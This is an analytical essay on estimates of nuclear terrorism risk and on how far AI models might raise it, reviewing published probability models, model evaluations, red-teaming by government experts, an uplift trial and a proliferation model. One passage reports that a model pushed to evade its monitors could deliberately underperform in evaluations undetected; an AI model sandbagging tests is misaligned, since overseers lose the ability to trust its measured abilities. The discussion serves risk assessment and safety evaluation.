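The often-quoted figure of 29% is correct, but Bunn called it "one plausible estimate" and invited readers to use their own numbers. Bunn says it matches the average in Lugar's survey by chance, so neither figure is evidence for the other.

Some of Bunn's inputs look high even by his own account. He counted between three and six known attempts to acquire nuclear weapons or material in the previous fifteen years, which would suggest a 10 to 20% chance per group per year. He raised this to 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With the known attempts alone and everything else unchanged, the ten-year risk falls to between 11 and 21%. Bunn also wondered whether he had overestimated terrorists' chances on the black market, since none of the known thefts of bomb material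 seemed to have involved a real buyer. But thieves who already have a buyer may be less likely to get caught.

### Mueller's twenty hurdles

Mueller also multiplied probabilities, but he divided the task much more finely, into 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome one after another, from finding trustworthy accomplices to setting off the finished bomb. If the group had a 50% chance at each, which he thought far too generous, its chance of overcoming all 20 would be 0.5²⁰, or slightly less than one in a million. At one in three per obstacle, it would be less than one in three billion. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) calls the likelihood of success "vanishingly small" and doubts that any terrorist group really wants the bomb.

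These odds are for one attempt, whereas Bunn's 29% is for a decade, but converting between them barely narrows the gap. If groups made six attempts in a decade, as in Bunn's example, Mueller's more generous odds would give about a six-in-a-million chance of an attack. Bunn's figure for a single attempt is almost 60,000 times Mueller's.

### Why are the estimates so far apart?

Small disagreements about each of 20 obstacles compound into a huge disagreement about the overall chance of success. Bunn's 5.6% per attempt is equivalent to a chance of roughly 87% of overcoming each obstacle. The two men's results could therefore differ by a factor of almost 60,000 if one thought a typical obstacle would stop half of the groups that faced it and the other thought it would stop about one in eight.

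Mueller's method also makes success look less likely the more finely one divides the task. Splitting "build the device" into five steps lowers the estimated chance of success unless one raises the chance at each step to compensate, even though the task is no harder. A group that is good at one step is probably good at others, so the steps aren't independent, and a group that fails at one may be able to try again. Mueller could reply that a 50% chance at each step was already generous to the terrorists. That may be true for some steps, but nobody has data on any of them.

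Bunn's model avoids this problem because it has only a few steps, but its result depends more on each number. He gives a group that has the material a 40% chance of making a working bomb. Mueller cites two senior physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, who concluded that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". Other specialists have the same dispute over tacit knowledge and crude designs. It cannot be settled from the record of actual groups, because none is known to have reached that step.

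Each side also suspects the other's motives or habits of thought. In 2005 the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Carl Bialik, whom Baxter and colleagues quote, argued that arms experts are naturally biased towards overstating risk, because a bigger threat makes their expertise more valuable. Mueller adds that such warnings have a poor record. In the early 1970s the weapon designer Theodore Taylor feared it was already too late to stop terrorists from building the occasional bomb, but more than three decades later they had not built one. Allison has conceded that he may have "slipped from analysis to advocacy" on a subject he feels so strongly about.

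People who take the threat more seriously reply that even a low probability matters when the result would be a catastrophe. Bunn told CBS News that "even a 1 percent chance over the next 10 years is a huge risk". Allison says it hardly matters whether the true figure is 51% or 15%, because prevention is cheap compared with the loss of a city. This is a good argument for guarding uranium, but it is less help in working out how much AI adds to the danger, because that depends on the probability Allison sets aside.

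Some people who worry about nuclear terrorism reject the highest estimates. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 10 to 20% a year. Jeffrey Lewis, who had helped estimate what a terrorist bomb would cost, objected on his blog, Arms Control Wonk (2007), that 20% a year compounds to near certainty over twenty years. He would have put the risk about ten times lower, and he found Bunn's calculation plausible.

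Scouras compares the published estimates in *Framing the Questions* and finds that the intuitive ones tend to cluster around 1% or 50%, which he takes as a sign that human intuition is too coarse for the question. Bunn's and Mueller's calculations at least let readers see which assumption they disagree with.

### What do the quiet years show?

No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb in the two decades since most of these estimates appeared. The table shows how likely that would have been if each estimate had been right and the risk had stayed constant.

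| Estimate | Chance of an attack in ten years | Chance of no attack in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin, 20% a year | 89% | 1% |
| Garwin, 10% a year | 65% | 12% |
| Allison, 2004 | 51% | 24% |
| Lugar survey, average | 29% | 50% |
| Bunn's example | 29% | 50% |
| Lugar survey, median | 20% | 64% |
| David Albright, 2005 (he said "less than 1%") | 1% | 98% |

The absence of attacks is therefore strong evidence against Garwin's upper figure but only weak evidence against Bunn's. If Bunn's example was right, the chance of twenty years without an attack was about 50%.

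Suppose that in 2006 someone thought the risk of nuclear terrorism was equally likely to be 29% or 1% per decade. Twenty years without an attack were about twice as likely under the lower figure (98% against 50%), so this person should now give the higher figure about a one-in-three chance. Their estimate of the risk over the next decade would fall from 15% to between 10 and 11%. Their belief in the higher figure would fall to 5% only after about ninety years without an attack, counting from 2006.

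Allison made a similar argument in his own defence, saying that one toss landing tails is very little evidence about whether a coin is slightly weighted towards heads. He then put the odds of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51% or more, and no attack happened in that decade either. His coin would land tails twice in a row about a quarter of the time, so he may only have been unlucky. But his estimate isn't much of a guide if it survives only because it is so hard to test.

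The lack of any known theft by terrorists is better evidence about the risk of nuclear terrorism than the lack of an explosion. Bunn's numbers imply about twelve serious attempts in twenty years, each with a one-in-five chance of obtaining a weapon or material. The chance that all twelve would fail is about 7%. No terrorist group is publicly known to have obtained either, though a theft could have gone unnoticed or a government could have kept one secret. If neither happened, groups have probably made fewer attempts than Bunn assumed or had a lower chance of success in each.

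All this assumes that the risk stayed the same, which it almost certainly did not. Governments spent heavily on counterterrorism and on securing nuclear material after 2001, partly because of warnings like Allison's. He may have been roughly right about the danger in 2004, and governments may then have reduced it. The absence of a nuclear terrorist attack since then is better evidence about the average risk over those years than about the risk now.

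### Has the material become harder to steal?

The risk of nuclear terrorism depends less on how much fissile material the world has than on how many sites hold it and how well the worst of them guard it. Bunn argues that a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is little more of a risk than a site with enough for ten.

By that standard the world became safer for about 25 years. Allison reports that 52 countries had weapons-usable material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016. Roecker gives the current number as 22. More than fifty civilian research reactors that once ran on highly enriched uranium have closed or switched to fuel that can't be used in a bomb. Bunn (2008), in *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, told a Senate committee that at many sites in the former Soviet Union the difference between security in 1994 and in 2008 was "like night and day". In his model, the ten-year risk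 falls from 29% to 14% if thieves' chances of success are halved and this has the effects he expected on the black market and on terrorists' willingness to try.

Progress has since slowed and in places reversed. Most American and Russian cooperation on securing material stopped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Roecker reports that the latest edition of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's Nuclear Security Index, which ranks countries, showed conditions getting worse for the first time in the countries with the most responsibility for nuclear materials. He blames growing stocks of plutonium, less openness between governments, and more violence and instability. He thinks nuclear security now gets less attention than it has in decades. Bialik's point applies here to some extent, because Roecker's employer exists to draw attention to nuclear security, but the reasons he gives are specific enough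 for others to check.

By 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had documented 18 seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium that the countries involved had confirmed. Its yearly incident totals are much larger because they include lost and stolen radioactive sources of every kind, and most of these incidents involve material that could never make a nuclear bomb. For 2023 it recorded 168 incidents and judged that six were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use.

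Iran is a newer worry. Allison counted the 2015 nuclear agreement among the things that had reduced the risk of nuclear terrorism, partly because it eliminated 98% of Iran's enriched uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran built its stockpile up again. Just before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which counts as highly enriched. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to check this material for five months, so outsiders could no longer confirm where all of it was. The danger of terrorists getting it would come mainly from a collapse of the state or from insiders, because the government has strong reason to guard uranium it has sacrificed so much to produce.

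### How far could AI raise these estimates?

If AI made it certain that a group with material could build a working bomb, the chance at that step in Bunn's example would rise from 40 to 100%, and the ten-year risk of an attack would rise from 29 to about 60%. Albright's 1% would rise to about 2.5% if we accept Bunn's 40% for the building step. If AI removed five of Mueller's 20 hurdles, a group's chance under his more generous odds would rise 32-fold, to about one in 33,000 per attempt.

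The baseline would matter even if a model were far less capable than this. If AI raised the chance of success at the building step by a tenth, from 40 to 44%, Bunn's ten-year figure would rise by two to three percentage points, and Albright's by a tenth of a percentage point. Two people who agree about what a model can do could therefore still differ by a factor of more than twenty on how much danger it adds.

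## What have tests of language models shown?

Public tests show that language models can give a good deal of correct information about nuclear engineering. No published trial seems to have tested whether a model would help anyone build a nuclear bomb. The closest one tested whether a model improved people's plans for smuggling nuclear material, and found no large benefit. The US government has also tested a company's models for nuclear risks, but in secret.

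### GPT-4 and faster research

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it asked outside specialists whether the model could help someone get nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. They put questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. With GPT-4, they gathered hard-to-find public information faster, in some cases saving several hours. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to let anyone make such a weapon.

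The specialists chose a sensible baseline, but they measured time rather than success, and OpenAI gave no separate figures for nuclear questions. Saving a few hours matters little to a group that needs a year to build a device and may never get the material. Repeated savings throughout the project would matter more, but a short list of questions cannot measure them.

### OpenAI's nuclear question sets

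In early 2025 OpenAI published results from tests of its models' nuclear knowledge in several system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a new model and its safety tests. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions for these tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the first set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on subjects that matter for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The second has 87 harder questions that require expert and tacit knowledge, connections between fields and extra calculations.

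Deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes long reports, did best on both sets, getting 77% of the general questions and 74% of the expert ones right. It had probably not memorised the answers, since OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* states that the questions cannot be found online. On the general set, it was only about three percentage points ahead of o1, an earlier model. On the expert set, GPT-4.5 beat the older GPT-4o by 9%, while OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports that o3-mini did about 10% worse than o1.

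These scores are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not report how well people do on the same nuclear questions. The 74% could be better or worse than a physics graduate would score. OpenAI did report human results for several of its biology tests. On one set of questions about tacit knowledge, GPT-4.5 scored 72%, and the consensus answers of human experts scored 80%.

The expert set is also small, with only 87 questions. Nine percentage points is about eight questions, and a score of 74% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Most of its topics concern radioactive sources, dirty bombs or sabotage. Only two topics, enrichment and improvised nuclear devices, are directly about making a nuclear bomb or the material for one, and OpenAI gave no separate score for them.

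### Why a quiz score isn't uplift

OpenAI described deep research's lead over o1 as "3% uplift", but that figure compares two models and doesn't measure how much better a person does with a model than without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone would score 76% on the expert questions using a search engine and the model. The model adds little if they would score 70% with the search engine alone, but a great deal if they would score only 20%. The model's own score of 74% is compatible with either case.

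A quiz also supplies the right questions, which a beginner might not know to ask. It can test only knowledge that someone has put into words, so a high score on "tacit knowledge" questions is weak evidence that a model can replace hands-on practice.

A test score doesn't translate simply into a chance of building a bomb. Suppose a project requires ten technical decisions, all of which have to be right. A group that relied on a model that was right 74% of the time would get all ten right about 5% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the group's chance would be about 35%, or seven times as high. Real projects are less rigid, because people can check their work and correct some mistakes. But small differences in quiz scores could matter more than they seem to, and a high score could matter less.

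### Ten experts and 123 conversations

OpenAI's second test of o3-mini came closer to how an attacker might use it. The data company Scale recruited ten radiological and nuclear experts, who held open-ended conversations with a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. The experts looked for ways it could help someone create a weapon, then rated each conversation against the risk levels in OpenAI's framework.

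OpenAI reports that the experts rated 61 of the 123 conversations as low risk, 54 as medium and 8 as high. Other experts reviewed the eight high-risk conversations and lowered all of them to medium or low. "Medium" meant roughly that a conversation offered meaningful extra help to people who were already experts, so the specialists thought they had found such help in more than four in ten conversations.

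These ratings are opinions about uplift, not measurements of it, because no experts attempted the same tasks without the model. The experts were also searching for the model's most dangerous abilities, so the share doesn't describe typical conversations. And OpenAI combined radiological and nuclear weapons in one category, so many of the medium ratings could be for help with dirty bombs.

OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the version it released "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing radiological or nuclear weapons. The two findings are consistent because the released version had safeguards. When OpenAI gave that version the prompts that had led to high ratings, it mostly refused, and all its answers received low ratings.

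For GPT-4.5 and deep research, OpenAI reported results from only the two question sets and came to the same conclusion. It added that fissile material and the equipment to produce it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. That is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot would be enough, but it did not come from testing the models.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon. It said a full evaluation would require help from the US Department of Energy.

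### What did the government test in secret?

Anthropic already had such help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA specialists had been "red-teaming" the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet since April, trying to get it to do things it shouldn't. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 so that they could also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

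Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. NNSA's specialists could compare Claude's answers with classified knowledge, which OpenAI's testers could not do. This matters because if a model worked out something still secret, it would give its user information unavailable in any library, and only people who already knew the secret would notice.

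Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found because the subject is sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The partnership later produced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. The public account of the pilot doesn't include the tasks, the number of testers or any scores, and it doesn't mention a comparison with people who lacked the model. The stated aim was to find out whether Claude would share dangerous information and whether people could abuse it, which is somewhat different from measuring how much better they would do with it.

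Anthropic kept offering these models to the public, which is weak evidence that the NNSA did not find that Claude could guide a beginner to a working bomb. The company would presumably have withdrawn the models after such a finding, but it might have added safeguards instead. Claude 3 Sonnet's release is not evidence either way, because the model was already on the market when the tests began. Any reassurance is also dated, since both models are now more than two years old.

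### A controlled trial of smuggling plans

The trial by Gupta and colleagues is the closest thing to a public measurement of nuclear uplift. Researchers from Amazon, which develops its own AI models, ran it with the firm Nemesys Insights and used an unreleased model they do not name. The nuclear part had 135 participants, none of whom had completed more than two courses in nuclear science. Each played a black-market smuggler who held apocalyptic beliefs, had $75,000, and wanted to get enough fissile material for one weapon and take it across a border.

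On the first day, 46 people spent six hours writing a plan with the model, while 89 wrote theirs with only the internet and an ordinary search engine. On the second day, 45 of those 89 spent another four hours revising their plans with the model. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

The model did not produce "material" uplift on either kind of expert's measures. This result is more convincing because the study's design should have made the model look better than it was. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so any improvement could have come simply from four more hours of work.

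But the test was not very sensitive to the kind of help that matters most. Where experts estimated a plan's chance of success from 0 to 100%, an improvement had to reach ten percentage points to count. Suppose plans had a 4% chance of success without the model and 8% with it. The model would have doubled a smuggler's chance of getting the material, but the four-point rise would not have counted. So the trial is good evidence only against a very large benefit.

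The researchers also asked whether plans made with the model were good enough to be dangerous in themselves. Technical experts gave the plans an average 8% chance of delivering the material, and the terrorism and crime specialists gave them 14%. Both figures were below the researchers' threshold of 17%, the share of known thefts or illicit transfers of high-risk nuclear material that may have succeeded. Authorities had recovered the material in 19 of those 23 cases.

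That threshold is uncertain because, with only 23 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 39%, and the data don't include thefts that nobody noticed.

The experts' percentages are also unreliable as literal probabilities. An 8% chance would mean that about one in twelve amateurs with $75,000 and a day or two of planning could smuggle enough fissile material for a bomb. By comparison, Bunn's example gave organised groups only a 20% chance of obtaining material or a weapon. The comparison between people with and without the model is more reliable, because an expert who overestimates one group's chances probably overestimates the other's too.

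Gupta and colleagues see theft and smuggling as the main nuclear danger, and note that introductory courses teach little about weapon design. But they left the building step out of their trial. A chatbot's knowledge of physics would be most useful there, so the original worry that AI could help terrorists build a nuclear weapon remains largely untested.

The researchers also left out experts because, they reasoned, experts can already plan an attack without a model. That makes sense for finding out whether AI creates new attackers, but it would miss the largest uplift if experts gain more from a model than beginners do. A real group would also have months to question the model, rather than a day. The researchers gave medium priority to finding out why the model had helped people produce expert-level nuclear plans.

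### Why was there uplift for dirty bombs?

In the radiological part of the same trial, the model did materially help participants. They played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to expose at least 100 people at a public event to dangerous radiation. The improvement was clearest in the technical quality of plans that people wrote from scratch. Experts judged that 68% of the plans made with the model's help reached an expert level of instruction, compared with 26% in the nuclear part. They gave these plans at least a 23% chance of delivering the weapon on average, above a threshold of 7%, which was based on the three of 42 known plots in which the plotters had actually used radioactive material.

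Amazon then trained the model on examples meant to stop it giving this kind of help, and updated its content moderation system. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test, though they give no figures. The result suggests that the safeguards worked under the test's conditions, but the model may still have had the underlying knowledge.

The trial does not show that AI helps people make dirty bombs but not nuclear ones, because the two tasks were too different. The radiological participants had to plan how to make and use a weapon, whereas the nuclear participants only had to plan how to get material and move it. The model helped with the radiological plans mainly on technical points, and the nuclear task left out the most technical part of making a nuclear bomb. The model might have helped with that part too, or the work might have been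 too hard for beginners even with its help.

Earlier studies do not fill the gap, since nine of the ten that Gupta and colleagues list dealt only or mainly with biology. The tenth is Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, for which Gupta and colleagues report no separate nuclear result. They describe it in a table as a controlled trial of CBRN tasks with 30 experts that found no significant uplift, but elsewhere they say that Anthropic's assessment had no control group.

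### What do companies publish now?

AI companies have since become less likely to publish nuclear tests of their models. A new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) divides dangerous capabilities into two lists. OpenAI measures the "Tracked Categories" each time it releases a major model. These are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Nuclear and radiological weapons are among the "Research Categories", which need more study before OpenAI can measure them rigorously or set firm rules.

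OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. It must be plausible, measurable and severe, it must go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these conditions nuclear weapons failed to meet. It was most likely measurability, since the company states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context".

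In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new rules, its safety group judged the models only on the three tracked categories. OpenAI no longer has to measure a model's nuclear abilities before each release. It still intends to share summaries of its research on the other dangers "where feasible", and to strengthen safeguards if a model could significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat without detection.

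xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it wrote that it does not evaluate nuclear or radiological capabilities at all. It judged the risk from its models to be generally low because the world already has strong systems to stop the spread of such weapons. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about those systems and not evidence about Grok.

Nuclear quiz scores from early 2025 may not apply to newer models, which are much more capable. At that time, none of OpenAI's models had reached the "high" risk level for cybersecurity. By September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical", the next level up, although it had rewritten the definitions in between. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

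Newer models may also be harder to test. When OpenAI's researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI saw this mostly when it had told the model to do it, so it is not evidence that Astra hides its abilities unprompted. But it is another reason for testers not to assume that a low score means a model lacks an ability.

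### Why is secrecy a problem for both sides?

Some of the knowledge needed to judge a chatbot's advice on building a bomb is classified. Outside testers can check the advice against published physics, but not against what weapon laboratories have learned from experience, so they might dismiss dangerous advice or be alarmed by advice that would fail. Dobson and Selden were in much the same position when they had to wait for experts with access to secrets to tell them whether their design would work.

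People with access to nuclear secrets can judge a model's answers, but they can't show the public how they reached their verdict. A company can't responsibly publish a conversation in which its model gave out alarming nuclear information, nor can it publish the questions government experts asked before declaring themselves satisfied with the model. Everybody else has to decide how far to trust the company, which may have reasons to make its model look powerful or safe.

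Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help a bomb-maker. But much of the information readers need to judge a test reveals nothing about weapons. The NNSA and Anthropic could say how many people took part, which kinds of help they tested, whether a comparison group worked without the model, and how large a difference they would have considered serious. Gupta and colleagues published all of this for their trial without publishing the plans.

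### "No uplift found" and "no public test"

When people say there is no evidence that AI helps terrorists build nuclear weapons, they might mean that researchers looked for such help and did not find it, or that nobody has published a suitable test. Which of these is true depends on the step in building a weapon.

| Task | Public evidence | Compared with people who lacked the model? |
|---|---|---|
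| Getting and moving fissile material | Gupta and colleagues: no material uplift for beginners | Yes |
| Designing and building a nuclear device | Quiz scores and expert ratings from OpenAI | No |
| Planning a radiological attack | Gupta and colleagues: material uplift before new safeguards | Yes |

A lack of evidence that a model would help build a nuclear device is reassuring only to the extent that trials could have detected such help. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain model would greatly help a group build a device, and a trial of device-building that would detect such help 80% of the time finds none. They should lower their estimate to about 5%. If the trial had tested only smuggling, their estimate for building should hardly change. If nobody had run a trial, it should stay at 20%, even if people kept saying there was no evidence.

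The lack of a public test is not evidence of danger either. Companies may have tested biology first because they think it is more likely to lead to disaster, and governments may have reassuring results that they can't release. Officials still have to choose between acting early, which may waste effort on a risk that turns out to be small, and waiting for proof, which may mean acting too late. Gupta and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, which calls this an "evidence dilemma".

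A weapons laboratory could reduce the uncertainty by repeating the Nth Country Experiment with two groups of newcomers, one using published sources and ordinary search tools and the other using a frontier model as well. Experts with access to classified information could then judge the designs without knowing which group produced them. The experiment would test only design on paper, as the original did, and the laboratory would surely keep the designs secret. But it could publish how far the model had narrowed the gap between a beginner and an expert, which no public test has measured.

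## Could AI help in ways other than explaining how a bomb works?

A group that learned bomb design from a chatbot would still have no fissile material, so help with getting some could matter more than help with physics. AI could also help a government run a secret weapons programme, and terrorists might later get material from that programme. But AI could also help the people who guard nuclear material, track smugglers and search for hidden nuclear plants.

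### Why do nuclear security experts start with the material?

Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, argue that the most urgent concern is whether a model could help someone get past the security around nuclear material and facilities. They think a non-state group might be able to build a crude bomb using information already public. If so, making chatbots refuse to discuss physics would achieve little, but the group could still be stopped by keeping it away from the material.

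Site security is also a practical place to start, because people can discuss how to protect a site from thieves who use AI without discussing how a bomb works. Studying whether AI could help build a bomb is hard without access to secrets, but that difficulty is no evidence that AI couldn't help.

### The 2025 workshops

In the second half of 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organisation, worked with the Frontier Model Forum to bring together nuclear security specialists and AI developers, who had had little contact. They held virtual meetings in July and October, consulted experts separately, and arranged a half-day meeting on 2 December. A panel discussion followed, with speakers from the IAEA, the police organisation INTERPOL, the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Forum. The published accounts don't name the other participants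 or give their number, so outsiders can't tell how wide a range of views they held.

The workshops covered people who might misuse general-purpose AI models to steal the most sensitive nuclear material, or to sabotage a facility badly enough to harm people outside it. The organisers left out bomb design, radioactive sources for a dirty bomb, and weaknesses in the AI systems that nuclear sites use.

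The experts mostly expected AI to speed up existing threats rather than create new ones. Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and learning the necessary skills, and carrying out the plan. The participants generally agreed that AI would help mainly before the attack itself, when an attacker has a lot to read and think about.

The Frontier Model Forum names three areas of concern:

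- gathering scattered public information about nuclear sites and drawing conclusions from it
- making and refining plans
- deceiving or manipulating staff

The experts worried most that AI would help attackers gather information. The nuclear industry publishes a great deal about its sites, partly so that the public can check that they are safe. In the past, anyone who wanted this information often had to request it and work through it by hand, and most would-be attackers could not have understood much of it. A language model can read the documents quickly and explain them, which would save attackers labour and give them expertise they lack, even if every document was already public.

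Some participants doubted how much of this was new, because computers could already sift large amounts of data before the latest models came out. The Forum calls its list preliminary and acknowledges that none of these abilities is specific to nuclear targets. The workshops collected opinions rather than measurements. The Forum calls AI an "accelerant", which could mean that it makes a successful theft twice as likely or only 1% more likely.

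AI companies paid for this work through the Frontier Model Forum, which funded the workshops. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its member firms fund it through fees and have representatives on the board that oversees it. Its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Case Lackner and Kara describe their report as independent research, but Kara was the Forum's AI safety manager when it came out.

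This matters because one of their conclusions suits the companies. They write that responsibility for reducing the risk will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community. The Forum similarly suggests that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites than on the abilities of AI models. There are good arguments for this view. AI developers cannot foresee every way a model could be misused against every kind of site, and they have little control over open-weight models once people have downloaded them. But readers have reason to want confirmation from people the companies don't pay.

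*UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the British government's latest National Risk Register includes both of these dangers to civil nuclear power plants. This supports the general concern about nuclear sites, though attacking a power plant differs from stealing material for a bomb.

### Why would a thief still have to get inside?

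Nuclear sites rely on "defence in depth", meaning that an intruder has to get past several independent barriers, so no single failure is enough to let them through. They also follow a "graded approach", with the strictest protection for the most dangerous material. Cameras and alarms detect intruders, barriers delay them, and guards respond. The delay is essential because an alarm does little good if the thief has gone before the guards arrive.

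As an invented example, suppose a gang has to get past three barriers and has a 20% chance at each, which gives it a 0.8% chance overall. If better planning raised its chance at each barrier to 25%, its overall chance would almost double, to 1.6%. A little help at every barrier can add up. But if AI guaranteed success at two of the barriers and was no use against the third, the gang would still have an 80% chance of failing.

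The third barrier might well be physical. Case Lackner and Kara think that attackers would probably need physical access to complete an attack on the highest-risk facilities. Even with a good plan, somebody would have to go there and leave with the material. Employees are a special problem because they are already allowed on the site. If AI helped an outsider deceive or recruit one of them, it could weaken several barriers at once, so they would no longer be independent.

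### Could AI help a state hide a weapons programme?

Governments can make much more use of technical advice than terrorists can, because they have the land, money and workforce to build a plant for producing fissile material. Their main difficulty is often finishing before other countries find out. Inspectors and intelligence agencies concentrate on the production of this material, which usually takes large buildings or gives off detectable traces. Assembling a weapon afterwards is much harder to detect.

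Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, model this as a race between hiding and finding. (David Allison works at Yale and is not the Graham Allison who made the 2004 forecast about nuclear terrorism.) Their paper concerns only states. They give one score to the technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and another to the technologies that help outsiders detect it, then subtract:

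*gap = concealment score − detection score*

Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, because most specialists think detection is ahead today. Commercial technology such as AI then raises concealment smoothly towards a ceiling of 120. Detection rises in jumps, because governments tend to improve it after a crisis. In the basic version, detection gains 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh.

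The gap determines the chance that outsiders detect a secret programme. Under the paper's formula, they detect 98% of programmes when concealment is 10 points behind and 12% when it is 10 points ahead. The chance never falls below 10%, however good concealment gets.

To estimate how often states will start secret programmes, Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance a year of doing so, or 0.05 attempts a year in total. They note that outsiders have uncovered four major secret programmes since 1991. Two of these began before then, and leaving them out gives a rate of 0.06 a year, close to their assumption.

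Because the chance of detection falls so steeply, the result depends almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. From then on, outsiders miss about nine attempts in ten, so the expected number of undetected attempts rises by about 0.045 a year (0.05 × 0.9). In the slowest scenario, concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years of the decade:

*expected undetected attempts ≈ 3.7 × 0.045 ≈ 0.17*

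*chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.17) ≈ 16%*

The table shows this chance for three speeds of AI progress. "Better detection" means three large improvements in detection, in the first, third and sixth years. These improvements also make detection more sensitive to the gap. "More states tempted" means attempts become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead.

| How fast concealment improves at first | Basic version | Better detection | More states tempted | Both |
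|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Doubles every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

If concealment improves at either of the two slower speeds, better detection greatly reduces the risk. At the fastest speed, better detection barely helps unless more states are tempted to seek a bomb, and even then the risk stays high. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should invest early in detection. They think that if AI advances very quickly, governments would gain more by restricting the technology or by giving states less reason to want a bomb.

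### What can the model not show?

Allison and Herzog say that their model is a way of organising the problem, not a prediction. Nobody has measured how fast AI improves a state's ability to hide a uranium plant, so they took their growth rates from elsewhere. The slowest matches the spread of technologies such as 3D printing, the middle one comes partly from the time between two OpenAI models, and the fastest comes from a claim that some AI abilities double every seven months. But AI's ability to write software can double without an equal improvement in a state's ability to hide a building from satellites.

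The scores have no natural units either, and the choice of numbers strongly affects which side wins. Concealment can rise to 120, but detection reaches only 82 even with all three large improvements. Concealment must therefore win eventually in every scenario unless detection improves again. In the slowest scenario, better detection seems to remove almost all the risk because the simulation ends after ten years. By the paper's formula, concealment would move ahead about four months later.

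Allison and Herzog also appear to make a mistake when discussing how sensitive their results are. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. Under their formula, it would cut the expected number of undetected attempts by only about 6%, since outsiders would miss 85% of well-hidden programmes instead of 90%.

The model also leaves out most of the politics. One country's secret programme may prompt a neighbour to start its own, and an alliance may persuade a government that it doesn't need a bomb. A state could also keep its programme secret for a decade and still fail to produce a weapon.

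Allison and Herzog respond to an objection to their whole approach, Montgomery's 2025 argument that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. They reply that AI differs from specialised machinery because people everywhere already use it, so a government would find skilled users among its own citizens. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the army's drone force. The reply is convincing for calculations and planning, but less so for industrial work, because people who are skilled with chatbots don't necessarily know how to run a uranium plant.

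The safest conclusion from the model is that if AI makes secret programmes much easier to hide, and detection improves only after crises, the world could lose much of its warning of new nuclear states. The paper provides no evidence that this has begun.

### How would a new nuclear state help terrorists?

A terrorist group might benefit from a state's weapons programme, though it couldn't copy one, with or without AI. Each new programme creates a stock of nuclear material, sites that store it and employees with access to it. If the programme is secret, international inspectors don't check the stock, and other countries can't help to protect it. Corrupt staff could steal some of the material, or the government could lose control of it in a war or revolution.

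Shaw, Williams and colleagues at the Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed 32 specialists, mostly about threats to states' nuclear forces, for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025). Several were seriously concerned that AI and advanced manufacturing could make weapons-usable material easier to get, especially through secret uranium enrichment. They also stressed how hard it is to build and maintain a nuclear weapons programme. Shaw and colleagues add that the spread of enrichment could make it harder to trace the material in an exploded bomb back to its source. A government that did not expect to be identified would have less to fear from giving material away.

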